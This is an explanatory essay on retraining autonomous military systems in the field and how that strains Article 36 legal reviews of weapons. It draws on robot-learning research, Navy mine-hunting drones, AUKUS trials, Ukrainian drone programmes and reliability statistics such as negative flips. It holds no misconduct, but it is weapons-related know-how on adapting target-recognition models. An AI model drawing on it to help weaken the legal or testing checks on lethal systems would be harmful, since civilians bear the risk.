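# Retraining military autonomy in the field and the legal review of weapons

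## What is a weapons review, and what does it mean for a weapon to keep learning?

A weapons review is a state's assessment of whether using a new or modified weapon would break international law. Officials or military lawyers carry it out before the weapon goes to the troops, working from a description of the weapon, the plan for its use and its test results. They may find the weapon unlawful, lawful, or lawful only under certain conditions.

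Legal review developed around weapons that stay the same. A bullet behaves in battle much as it did on the test range, and a legal opinion on it holds for as long as factories make it to the same design. The behaviour of a weapon that contains machine-learning software depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer has tuned using example data such as labelled pictures of vehicles. Engineers can tune the weights again with new examples, which changes how the weapon behaves without changing its hardware. Field retraining means retuning a system already in operational use, with data or corrections gathered during that use. Armies want to do this because battlefields change quickly, but it troubles lawyers because their opinion covered the weapon as it was when they examined it.

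### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It applies in peacetime as well as in war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The drafters did not define the key terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, by the international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026), examines what they have come to mean.

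A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and most states that review weapons count the whole weapon system as the weapon, including sensors critical to the attack. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that proposes targets to human analysts. A method is the general way in which a force uses a weapon, such as sending drones in swarms. An existing weapon also counts as "new" if it has been changed enough, though lawyers disagree about how much change is enough.

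The duty to review a weapon begins while a state is still studying it. A light review is enough at that stage, but the scrutiny should increase as the weapon moves into development. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's opinion. Article 36 does not specify who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but Buchan accepts that a single official could do it, or even a commander with a legal adviser, if the reviewer knows the law and understands the weapon well enough to apply it. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse.

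More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but far fewer seem to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct them. The figure is old, and governments usually keep their reviews secret, so some may be conducting them without outsiders knowing. Even so, Buchan concludes that many parties probably fail to meet the obligation.

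The United States is not a party. It reviews weapons anyway, as a matter of its own policy, and has done so under standing rules since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*. The habit is older than the rules. In answers to a questionnaire from a Swedish research institute, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) gave an example from the First World War, when the Army's lawyers found newly designed armour-piercing ammunition lawful. (Pilots still hesitated to use it, for fear of what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.)

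The United States has said explicitly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that all states must review weapons anyway, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Buchan agrees in part, reading the Conventions as requiring a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during study and development, and only against international humanitarian law. On the American view, then, the Pentagon is free to redesign its review process as it likes, but remains bound by international humanitarian law whenever it uses the weapon.

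### What an American reviewer looks for

US policy requires an authorised attorney to review every weapon the military means to acquire. The Department of Defense told the institute that the attorney should consider three questions, which it took from its Law of War Manual:

- Is the weapon's intended use "calculated to cause superfluous injury"? Lawyers also call this unnecessary suffering: harm to combatants beyond what any military purpose could justify.
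- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? This means that troops cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.
- Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits? Lasers designed to blind people permanently are one such class.

Most weapons pass the review. When one does, the attorney considers whether any special restrictions apply to its use, and may advise on training, doctrine or rules of engagement that would help troops stay within the law. But an American reviewer acting alone cannot normally impose conditions on a weapon, and the Department describes its lawyers as supporting the acquisition process, not leading it.

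Some of these questions matter more for software than others. Retraining a model that recognises tanks does not alter the missile or its warhead, so the answers about suffering and prohibited classes will seldom change. But the answer about indiscriminateness could change, because the software may determine what the missile flies towards.

### Why a weapon that selects targets brings in targeting law

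Traditionally, a reviewer could leave most of the law on targeting to the commander. The Department of Defense said in 2017 that targeting issues "generally are not determinative of the lawfulness of a weapon". A lawyer reviewing a rifle can say little about whether a rifleman will fire it at a soldier or a farmer years later, because that depends on the rifleman and the circumstances.

An autonomous weapon system upsets this division of labour. In US policy, the term means a weapon that can choose its targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do. Such a system can be simple. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some of the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. Each of these weapons strikes when a sensor reading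 matches a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. Whoever activates the weapon does not choose the particular target and probably will not know in advance when or where the strike will happen.

Three rules of targeting law then become hard to apply in the usual way. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that is likely to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage expected from it. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. How each rule applies depends on the circumstances. In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires into dense woodland at a rustling sound is likely to be making an indiscriminate attack, but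 the same shot is probably lawful if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from those trees.

People still have to make these judgements, but with an autonomous weapon they must make them earlier. In the ICRC's view, whoever activates the weapon has to be satisfied that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. They can't do that without knowing how the weapon behaves, and much of that knowledge has to come from testing and review.

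A reviewer may approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when travelling fast over rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could clear it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions under which the test results hold. The checklist is reliable only to the extent that the vehicle in the field still matches the one that was tested.

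The ICRC goes further on some learning weapons. It argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after activation, so that its user cannot understand or predict what it will do, in which case no checklist could make it lawful. The ICRC is also asking states for a new treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require.

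### Legal review, testing and policy approval

In public debates about autonomous weapons, people often use "review" to mean several different things. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three of them, each with its own purpose.

In test and evaluation, engineers measure what the system can do and where it fails, such as how often it recognises a tank, at what distance and in what weather. They also test what happens when it loses its radio link. Legal review uses those measurements to determine whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. It does not settle whether the weapon is efficient, ethical or worth the money, and Buchan is explicit that Article 36 requires none of those assessments. In policy approval, officials decide whether they want the weapon in service. For certain autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires top Pentagon officials to give that approval before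 development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this senior review as an addition to the standard process. The directive may soon change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), in Just Security, reported in July that the White House had told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

A weapon can pass one of the three processes and fail another. A drone might hit its targets very accurately in tests but belong to a prohibited class of weapon, or senior officials might refuse to field a lawful drone because they think the risk of an accident is too high. But Wood and Hamilton note that all three processes draw on the same evidence, most of which describes how the system behaves. If retraining makes that evidence out of date, the engineers, lawyers and senior officials all lose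 the basis for their decisions.

### Offline and online learning

How serious this is depends partly on when the learning happens. In offline learning, engineers collect data, train the model on it, and release a fixed version. The weapon may get another version next month, but it does not learn between releases. In online learning, which legal writers also call in situ learning, the model keeps adjusting itself while the system operates. Two machines that were identical when they left the factory can then behave differently because they have processed different data.

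The distinction between offline and online learning is about timing and has little to do with place. Suppose a vehicle records each operator intervention (each moment when a person takes over from the machine), and a technician at the unit retrains the model overnight on those recordings and loads the result in the morning. This field retraining is fast, but it is still offline learning. The distinction matters to the reviewer because offline learning produces a finished version that, if there is time, someone could test and a lawyer could examine before anyone uses it. Online learning produces no such version unless someone stops the process to take a copy.

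Most of the legal concern is about online learning. Buchan observes that even thorough testing has limits when a system can keep learning throughout its life, since it may develop behaviour that nobody saw in the tests. Offline learning also carries risks. Wood and Hamilton point out that a small change to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are hard to work out afterwards. Reviewers can examine a fixed version of the model, but they still have to work out where to look.

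### Learning to move and learning to recognise targets

Whether retraining calls for a weapons review also depends on what the system is learning. A self-driving supply truck that keeps braking for tall grass needs correction, and a bad correction could cause it to run someone over. That risk is a matter for safety testing, but probably not for a weapons review. The ICRC does not treat a system as an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself, and Buchan concludes that AI used for navigation on military aircraft or vessels is not a means of warfare under Article 36. According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms.

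Retraining the part of a weapon that recognises or engages targets changes what the weapon will attack. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again when machine learning alters how it recognises or engages targets.

The distinction is less clear when the vehicle that is learning to drive also carries a gun. If the crew of Buchan's machine-gun vehicle teaches it to cross rough ground faster, its targeting software stays the same. But the vehicle now spends its time in the conditions in which it confuses civilians with combatants, and the reviewer did not clear it for those conditions.

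### Tyres on tanks

A scenario from the Future of Warfare and the Law Symposium, held in May 2025, illustrates these distinctions. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe it in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The opposing force's autonomous weapons need a software update because their sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. The enemy will no doubt try something else soon, so an update that takes weeks may be useless by the time it arrives. McKee and Colclough write that forces may need to make such changes in the field, sometimes within hours.

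The crew only wants the weapon to attack tanks again, as it did last week. Offline learning can fix the problem, by gathering and labelling images of tanks with tyres on them, retraining the model and loading the new version. But this changes target recognition, where the legal stakes are highest, and could introduce an error the crew would not notice. If the model learns from a few hundred hurriedly gathered pictures that tyres are a sign of a tank, it might also react to a farm trailer loaded with tyres. The lawyers relied on test results for an earlier model that had not learned to associate tyres with tanks.

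Does a correction like this need a new legal review, and if so, can anyone do one in the hours available? One view is that field retraining undermines review, because troops use a weapon that no lawyer has assessed. Another is that review can adapt, for example by approving certain kinds of change in advance or by letting lawyers closer to the front decide. A third is that a weapon nobody can update is the worse risk, because it will keep making mistakes that its operators know about and the enemy has learned to exploit.

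## How do operators retrain an autonomous system in the field?

In July 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin began a three-year project on ground robots that soldiers could teach by driving them. Army researcher Craig Lennon said in the Army's announcement, *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), that letting autonomous systems "learn new behaviors after fielding" would be a significant step in how the Army trains, approves and uses them. He hoped that robots might eventually learn in the field without being brought home for checks.

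Lennon gave the example of a robot that can follow the procedure for crossing a danger area but has never crossed a river with the load it now must carry. While rehearsing the mission, a soldier finds a river in friendly territory and drives the loaded robot across by remote control. The soldier repeats this until the system can give some assurance that it has learned to cross safely and by the correct procedure. On the mission, the robot crosses by itself. The robot is also meant to estimate its confidence in a new skill so that soldiers can decide when to rely on it.

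When the Army announced this plan, it quoted a 2019 warning from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The board said that a system that learns throughout its life could learn something outside its intended use, and that nobody had a settled way to keep certifying that it hadn't. The researchers planned to spend the first year in simulation and move to a real test vehicle by mid-2022.

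### Working backwards from the route a person drove

A machine can learn from a human driver through inverse optimal control, also known as inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary route planner gives each type of ground a penalty per metre and picks the route with the lowest total. Engineers usually set the penalties. Inverse optimal control starts with a route that a person drove and works out which penalties would have made the planner choose it.

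A soldier might drive a robot along 120 metres of gravel to avoid an 80-metre short cut through mud. If that choice was sensible, the penalty per metre for mud must be at least one and a half times the penalty for gravel. The program plans a route using its current penalties and compares it with the soldier's. It then raises the penalty for ground that only its own route crossed, lowers it for ground that only the soldier's route crossed, and plans again, repeating this until the two routes roughly agree.

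*APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier projects that used this approach to learn driving styles, considerate behaviour around people, and how strongly to avoid different kinds of terrain. One weakness of the method is that a route shows what the driver preferred but not why. If the soldier avoided the mud because it might be mined, the robot will still learn to avoid mud, and may later avoid mud that is harmless.

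### Learning a planner's settings from one drive

Xiao and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory, instead kept a standard navigation planner and taught it only new settings. These included its top speed, how many possible movements it considers at each moment, and how much room it leaves around obstacles. Experts normally tune these settings by hand and usually settle on one compromise that works tolerably in most places.

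For the main experiment, one of the researchers drove a small four-wheeled robot through a maze for 52 seconds with an Xbox controller. The driver was intentionally someone who did not know how the planner worked. A program then divided the recording wherever the surroundings and the driving changed together. It found four stretches: a path with curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. For each stretch, another program searched for the settings that would make the planner drive most like the person. The search took about eight hours on a laptop.

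With the manufacturer's settings, the robot failed in eight of ten attempts at the narrow corridor. With the learned settings, it got through every time and finished the whole maze in 43 seconds on average, faster than the person who had taught it. When the researchers instead fitted a single group of settings to the entire drive, the robot failed in at least nine of ten attempts in three of the four areas, so much of the benefit came from recognising which kind of place the robot was in.

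The researchers repeated the exercise with a different robot in a university hallway, using a 17-second demonstration and about two hours of computing. The robot then matched the demonstration more closely than it did with settings that roboticists had spent several days tuning.

### Learning only from corrections

Someone who already has a working robot does not need to demonstrate everything. They can watch it drive and take over when it goes wrong. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, an overlapping team that also included an Army Research Laboratory scientist, built a method around these operator interventions. It works as follows:

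1. The robot makes a mistake. It may be stuck or about to hit something, in which case the person has to rescue it. Or it may only be driving slowly or clumsily, in which case the person can choose to improve on it.
2. The person stops the robot, drives it back to where the trouble began, and drives that stretch properly. The robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands.
3. A program fits a new group of planner settings to that short recording.
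4. A small neural network trains on all the recordings, so that it can recognise similar places later and give a confidence score for each guess.
5. When the robot next drives itself, it uses the new settings only if the network is confident that it is in one of those places. Otherwise it uses the original settings.

The formula for the third step is:

θᵢ = arg min over θ of Σₜ [ λ₁ (vₜ − v̂ₜ(θ))² + λ₂ (ωₜ − ω̂ₜ(θ))² ]

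Here θ is a complete group of settings, eight numbers in this experiment, and θᵢ is the group that the program chooses for intervention i. The person's commands at moment t are vₜ, the forward speed, and ωₜ, the rate of turn. v̂ₜ(θ) and ω̂ₜ(θ) are the commands the planner would have given from the same sensor readings with settings θ. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much an error in speed matters compared with an error in turning. The formula adds up the squared differences over the whole recording, and "arg min" means the settings that make this total smallest. To find them, the program tries many groups of settings, keeps the best ones, and tries variations on them, which requires no information about how the planner works internally.

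In the fifth step, the confidence threshold was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot also took a majority vote over its last few guesses, so that one bad guess would not make it switch settings.

One of the researchers followed the robot round an obstacle course and intervened four times, with two rescues and two improvements. The team then timed the robot on that course and on one it had not seen before. These are average times over five runs, with 200 seconds as the penalty for getting stuck:

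| | Original settings | Two rescues only | All four interventions | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 134.0 s | 77.4 s | 70.6 s | 78.0 s |
| New course | 109.2 s | 71.0 s | 59.0 s | 62.0 s |

The full demonstration produced slightly worse results than the four interventions, even though it contained more data. Where the robot already drove well, the person had been more cautious than the robot, and the robot learned the unnecessary caution.

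The team also ran 25,200 trials on 300 simulated courses. After learning from all four interventions, and with the confidence check on, the robot was significantly faster than with its original settings on 44% of the courses and significantly slower on 3%. When it had learned only from the two rescues and had no confidence check, it always used settings meant for tight spots, and it was slower than with its original settings on half of the courses and faster on only a tenth. Restoring the check removed nearly all of this harm. The check made little difference when the robot had learned from all four interventions, perhaps because it had also learned settings for open ground.

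A correction that works in one place can make the robot perform worse in others unless something limits where it applies. One of the rescues reduced the margin that the robot kept around obstacles from 30 centimetres to 2. The smaller margin is reasonable in a gap barely wider than the robot, but not on a path with people. Whether the robot uses the small margin in the right places depends on a neural network trained on four short recordings.

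On the other hand, an engineer can inspect everything this method changes. The fitting happens between drives (offline learning), and while driving the robot only chooses among five fixed groups of settings. These would fit on one page, and an engineer could question individual values, such as the 2-centimetre margin.

In the experiment, a researcher corrected the robot by first driving it back to where the mistake began, which a soldier under fire may be unable to do. Wang and colleagues suggested learning without this step as future work. In *APPLR*, Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) objected that what a robot learns from demonstrations is limited by where someone has driven it and how skilled the driver was. Their version learned to choose settings by trial and error in many simulated environments.

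### Retraining a neural network

These methods adjust a handful of numbers in a conventional planner. Target-recognition models and many newer robot controllers are instead neural networks, which may have millions of weights. Engineers usually update a trained network by fine-tuning it, which means repeatedly measuring its errors on new examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Robot foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, can also be fine-tuned, and they may need relatively few new examples because they have already learned from a wide range of data.

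Interventions can supply training examples. For a network that drives, each example pairs the camera footage with what the person did. For a network that recognises targets, a soldier supplies a label by drawing a box round a tank that the model missed, or by rejecting a box that it drew round a tractor.

Unlike in the planner methods, all the tasks here share the same weights. Adjusting them to recognise tanks with tyres may also change how the network recognises trucks, and nobody can see this by reading the weights. The network also won't automatically return to its old behaviour in unfamiliar places unless engineers keep the old version and build a way to switch back. Xiao and colleagues kept their conventional planner for a similar reason. They argued that replacing the planner with a network loses much of the planner's reliability, and noted one team's report that its robot might flip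 over during training.

### Where the retraining happens

How fine-tuning affects legal review depends largely on who does it and where. Suppose a brigade has ten units with ten armed vehicles each, and all the vehicles start with the same target-recognition model.

If each vehicle changes its own weights, the brigade could soon have a hundred different models. One vehicle might classify a farm trailer as a tank while the vehicle parked beside it does not, because one has spent the week in a village and the other in a forest. The advantage is that a vehicle can adapt even when the enemy is jamming its radio. But training takes more computing power than running a model, and the vehicle needs a source of correct answers. If its crew are not correcting it, it may have to train on its own classifications, including the wrong ones.

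If a technician in each unit collects the recordings from its ten vehicles and fine-tunes one model overnight, the brigade has ten models, one per unit. Each should suit the ground where that unit is fighting. The models will become more different over time, because each night's fine-tuning starts from the unit's own previous version. A vehicle that transfers to another unit will need that unit's model, or it will behave differently from the vehicles around it.

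If the units send their recordings to a rear facility, engineers there can train one model, test it and release it to every unit. The vehicles then differ only when some have not yet received the update, or when the engineers have made separate versions for different regions. This arrangement is the easiest to review, but it depends on moving large amounts of data out of a war zone and the finished model back in.

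### Mine-hunting drones

The US Navy uses the rear-facility arrangement for underwater drones that look for mines. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, a model picks out shapes that might be mines, and sailors review the images. The model needs frequent retraining because a mine on sand looks different from a mine among rocks. An official on the project told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that enemy tactics keep changing.

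Getting a new model onto the Navy's underwater drones used to take six months. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began Project AMMO to speed this up. The office hired five companies to build software for tracking, changing and redeploying models, Verdict reported, while the Navy's own machine-learning developers concentrated on the models. In a 2023 exercise the Navy cut the update time to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Part of the saving came from sending new models to the drones when they surface, so the Navy no longer has to take the drones out of the water.

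The project has since grown. In April 2026 the Navy awarded one of the companies, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, linked the contract to the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's software lets the Navy monitor how models perform in use, find their failures and send out corrections. A Domino executive told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The executive was describing a hypothetical, and the Navy had not commented. The U.S. Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, put the first year of the contract at $16.6 million, and the rest depends on four optional extensions.

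This is field retraining of target recognition, on drones that were already deployed in the Indo-Pacific in 2024. But sailors do not retrain anything themselves, and the drones in these accounts find mines without attacking them. In 2024 officials told Bloomberg that they were exploring the use of the same technology to identify enemy ships and planes, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the project was expanding beyond mine countermeasures.

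### Drones retrained in flight

In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, flew a swarm of drones over an airfield in southern England to detect and track military vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) said the trial had achieved "live retraining at the edge of models in flight", and called it a world first. "At the edge" means on or near the machines rather than in a distant data centre. The UK Government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) made the same claim.

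The Australian department did not explain how the drones in the AUKUS demonstration were updated in flight. The drones might have adjusted their own weights as they flew, which would be online learning. Or engineers on the ground might have trained a new version and sent it up by radio, which would be offline learning with very quick delivery. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* interpreted the update as an upload, and noted that the US Air Force had already updated target-recognition software on a U-2 spy plane in flight. The drones were on a surveillance mission.

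Later trials came closer to the use of weapons. In 2024 the partners tested drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground", according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. An AUKUS team of AI specialists retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, said the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt to an unexpected threat in under ten hours. That schedule does not leave much time for testing.

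In 2026 the soldiers who flew the drones had a larger part in the training. At the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, they sent up to six drones at a time to search woodland for targets. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), the models improved by repeatedly identifying possible targets and receiving confirmation. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called entering large numbers of images of battlefield objects "a mammoth task". Of the cases here, this most resembles retraining at the unit, because the soldiers supplied the examples and Australian defence engineers worked alongside them.

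The partners also exchanged models. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, described retraining models in the field and rapidly swapping them between countries as "a real force multiplier". Swapping can reduce the differences between armies' drones but can also spread a mistake. A model that British soldiers corrected in the morning might be running on an Australian drone by the afternoon. If that drone were part of a weapon, Australia could not simply rely on a British legal opinion.

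All of these were trials. In 2024 the British government said that the technology would go onto national platforms once it was proven.

### Battlefield data in Ukraine

In Ukraine, developers retrain models for armed drones that are already used in combat. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the situation around the end of 2024. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, because the models can run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. They often sell the models as part of a module, a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera, which can be installed in a small attack drone or a gun turret on a ground vehicle. CSIS found that the recognition models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy gets better at evading them.

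AI-enhanced drones were still few in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

Some companies collect data through their own battlefield operations, and the government supplies more. By June 2026, over 100 companies had access to a secure government platform for training and checking models, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The platform holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The ministry says service members collected these images. A ministry official told UNITED24 Media that developers send in their code and train on the platform but cannot copy the data out. A second platform, Avengers Labs, offers Ukrainian and foreign companies millions of labelled frames from combat missions, according to Ukrinform's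 *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*.

This retraining happens in the rear, at many separate facilities. Soldiers supply the recordings, and company engineers use them to produce new versions. Because so many companies release models, those at the front can vary widely even if none of them changes by itself. Learning on board would make little sense for many of these drones, because they blow themselves up and have no later mission on which to use what they learned.

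Ukrainian drones combine target recognition with navigation. Once a drone has locked on to a target, often about a kilometre away, it can fly the last stretch without a radio link. CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%, which helps explain the demand for it. People still decided whether to engage, but the ministry has called for interceptor systems that can detect, identify and destroy enemy drones independently.

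### Does any armed system retrain its own targeting?

The public accounts of the AUKUS, Navy and Ukrainian programmes do not describe an armed system that changes its own targeting during operations. The Army-backed research on learning from demonstrations and interventions studied navigation with unarmed robots. The other cases mainly involve target recognition, and wherever the process is clear, people retrain the model and load a fixed version. The 2023 AUKUS trial may have worked differently, but its drones only gathered information.

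Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this. A military that had such a weapon would have good reason not to announce it, and even the governments that advertised retraining in flight gave few details. The technical barriers are also falling. A vehicle that can record its crew's corrections and has enough computing power to train on them has most of what it would need to retrain its own targeting, if someone chose to set it up that way.

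## What can testing show about a system that has just been retrained?

After a unit retrains a targeting model overnight, the weapon runs a version that nobody has tested. The lawyer who cleared the weapon relied on tests of an earlier version and needs to know how much of that evidence still applies.

### How many trials it takes to support a failure rate

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p. It passes a trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers often ask for 95% confidence. This means choosing n large enough that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

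(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05)

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality turns round in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative.

The system must pass 2,995 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to support one below 1 in 10,000. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. If the system fails once, supporting the 1 in 1,000 rate takes about 4,740 trials.

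The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one video of a parked truck are closer to one trial than to three thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a flawless record may only mean that the testers' method never produced the inputs on which the system fails. For example, a model that mistakes farm trailers for tanks can get a perfect score on a test set with no farm trailers in it.

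### What an update does to the count

The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the test. Retraining may change p, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the usual rule that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A unit that can run 200 realistic trials a day would need 15 days to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, so it could never support that rate if it retrained the system every night.

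Safety standards for railways, cars and industrial equipment allow "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a product's service record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out what such an argument has to assume. The new environment must be similar to the old one, and someone must have been able to observe and record every failure. The product must also be essentially the same, and according to the paper, even fixing a bug usually makes it a different product.

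Their examples show what happens when these assumptions fail. Engineers reused a guidance subsystem from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, and tested it less because of its good record. On the first flight, in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed the software. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of a fault that appeared only when someone typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it. In both cases, earlier use had not exposed a fault that was already there.

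Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much old evidence can count towards a new version of a self-driving car. They used conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to say in advance how likely every possible failure rate is. The conservative version needs only a partial belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Many complete sets of beliefs would fit that partial belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

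In their example, the developers want to show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The formula above requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. When the developers release a new version, the number of extra miles depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. The last column below applies the same method to a targeting model whose failure rate must be below 1 in 1,000 trials. It assumes that the old version passed 755 trials and the assessor began with 90% confidence that the true failure rate was 1 in 100,000 or better.

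| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles for the car | Extra trials for the targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 200 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 1,900 |

At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting the old version but can say only that the new one is probably no worse.

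These assumptions are generous for a weapon. Zhao and colleagues justify the initial 90% by pointing to simple safety systems in the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The same confidence would be hard to defend for a neural network that recognises vehicles. Old evidence can also count for little even when the software has not changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

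*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an older result that, after a failure and a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero. Field retraining usually begins with a failure. If an assessor clears the record when the crew loads the new model, the assessor also discards the evidence of the missed tanks that made the crew retrain it.

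### Negative flips

To find out whether the new version is worse, an assessor would naturally run both versions on the same test images. Take an invented example with 10,000 images. The old model gets 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 700 wrong, so accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%. The difference of 300 is a net figure:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,800 | 200 |
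| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

Retraining fixed 500 errors and created 200 new ones. Each new error is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Suppose that 500 of the images show civilian vehicles, and that the old model mistook 5 of them for military vehicles. If the new model repeats those 5 mistakes, and 40 of the negative flips are also civilian vehicles that it mistakes for military ones, it now makes 45 such mistakes. Its error rate on civilian vehicles has risen from 1% to 9%, although its overall score has improved. A commander who relied on the old figure when activating the weapon would badly underestimate the risk to civilians, and a reviewer who saw only the overall score would have no reason to object. If all 200 negative flips had instead been enemy tanks that the new model overlooks, the weapon would be less useful but no more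 dangerous to civilians.

Testers need separate scores for the groups that the law protects, and small groups are hard to test. Even if a system classified 500 civilian images without a mistake, testers could conclude only that its error rate on such images is probably below about 0.6%.

Negative flips are common. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two copies of one network, identical except for their random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate. But their results differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one copy with the other would create new errors on about 5.2%. Simply retraining a smaller network produced negative flips on 6.44% of the images.

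The researchers reduced this rate to 2.35%, with hardly any change in accuracy, by training the new model to match the old one, especially where the old one was right. Averaging the answers of many networks reduced it to 1.70% but required about sixteen times as many weights, which is a lot to fit on the cheap chips in small attack drones.

Negative flips, the cases an old model got right and its retrained version gets wrong, become more common when the model is taught new categories, because these have to fit in among the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi et al., 2025) reports a negative flip rate of 9.15% on ImageNet when categories were added without any countermeasure. The paper's best method reduced the rate to about 6.0%, and on a dataset of smaller images it reduced the rate from 14.04% to 9.26%. An army that adds a new type of enemy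 vehicle to its model faces the same difficulty.

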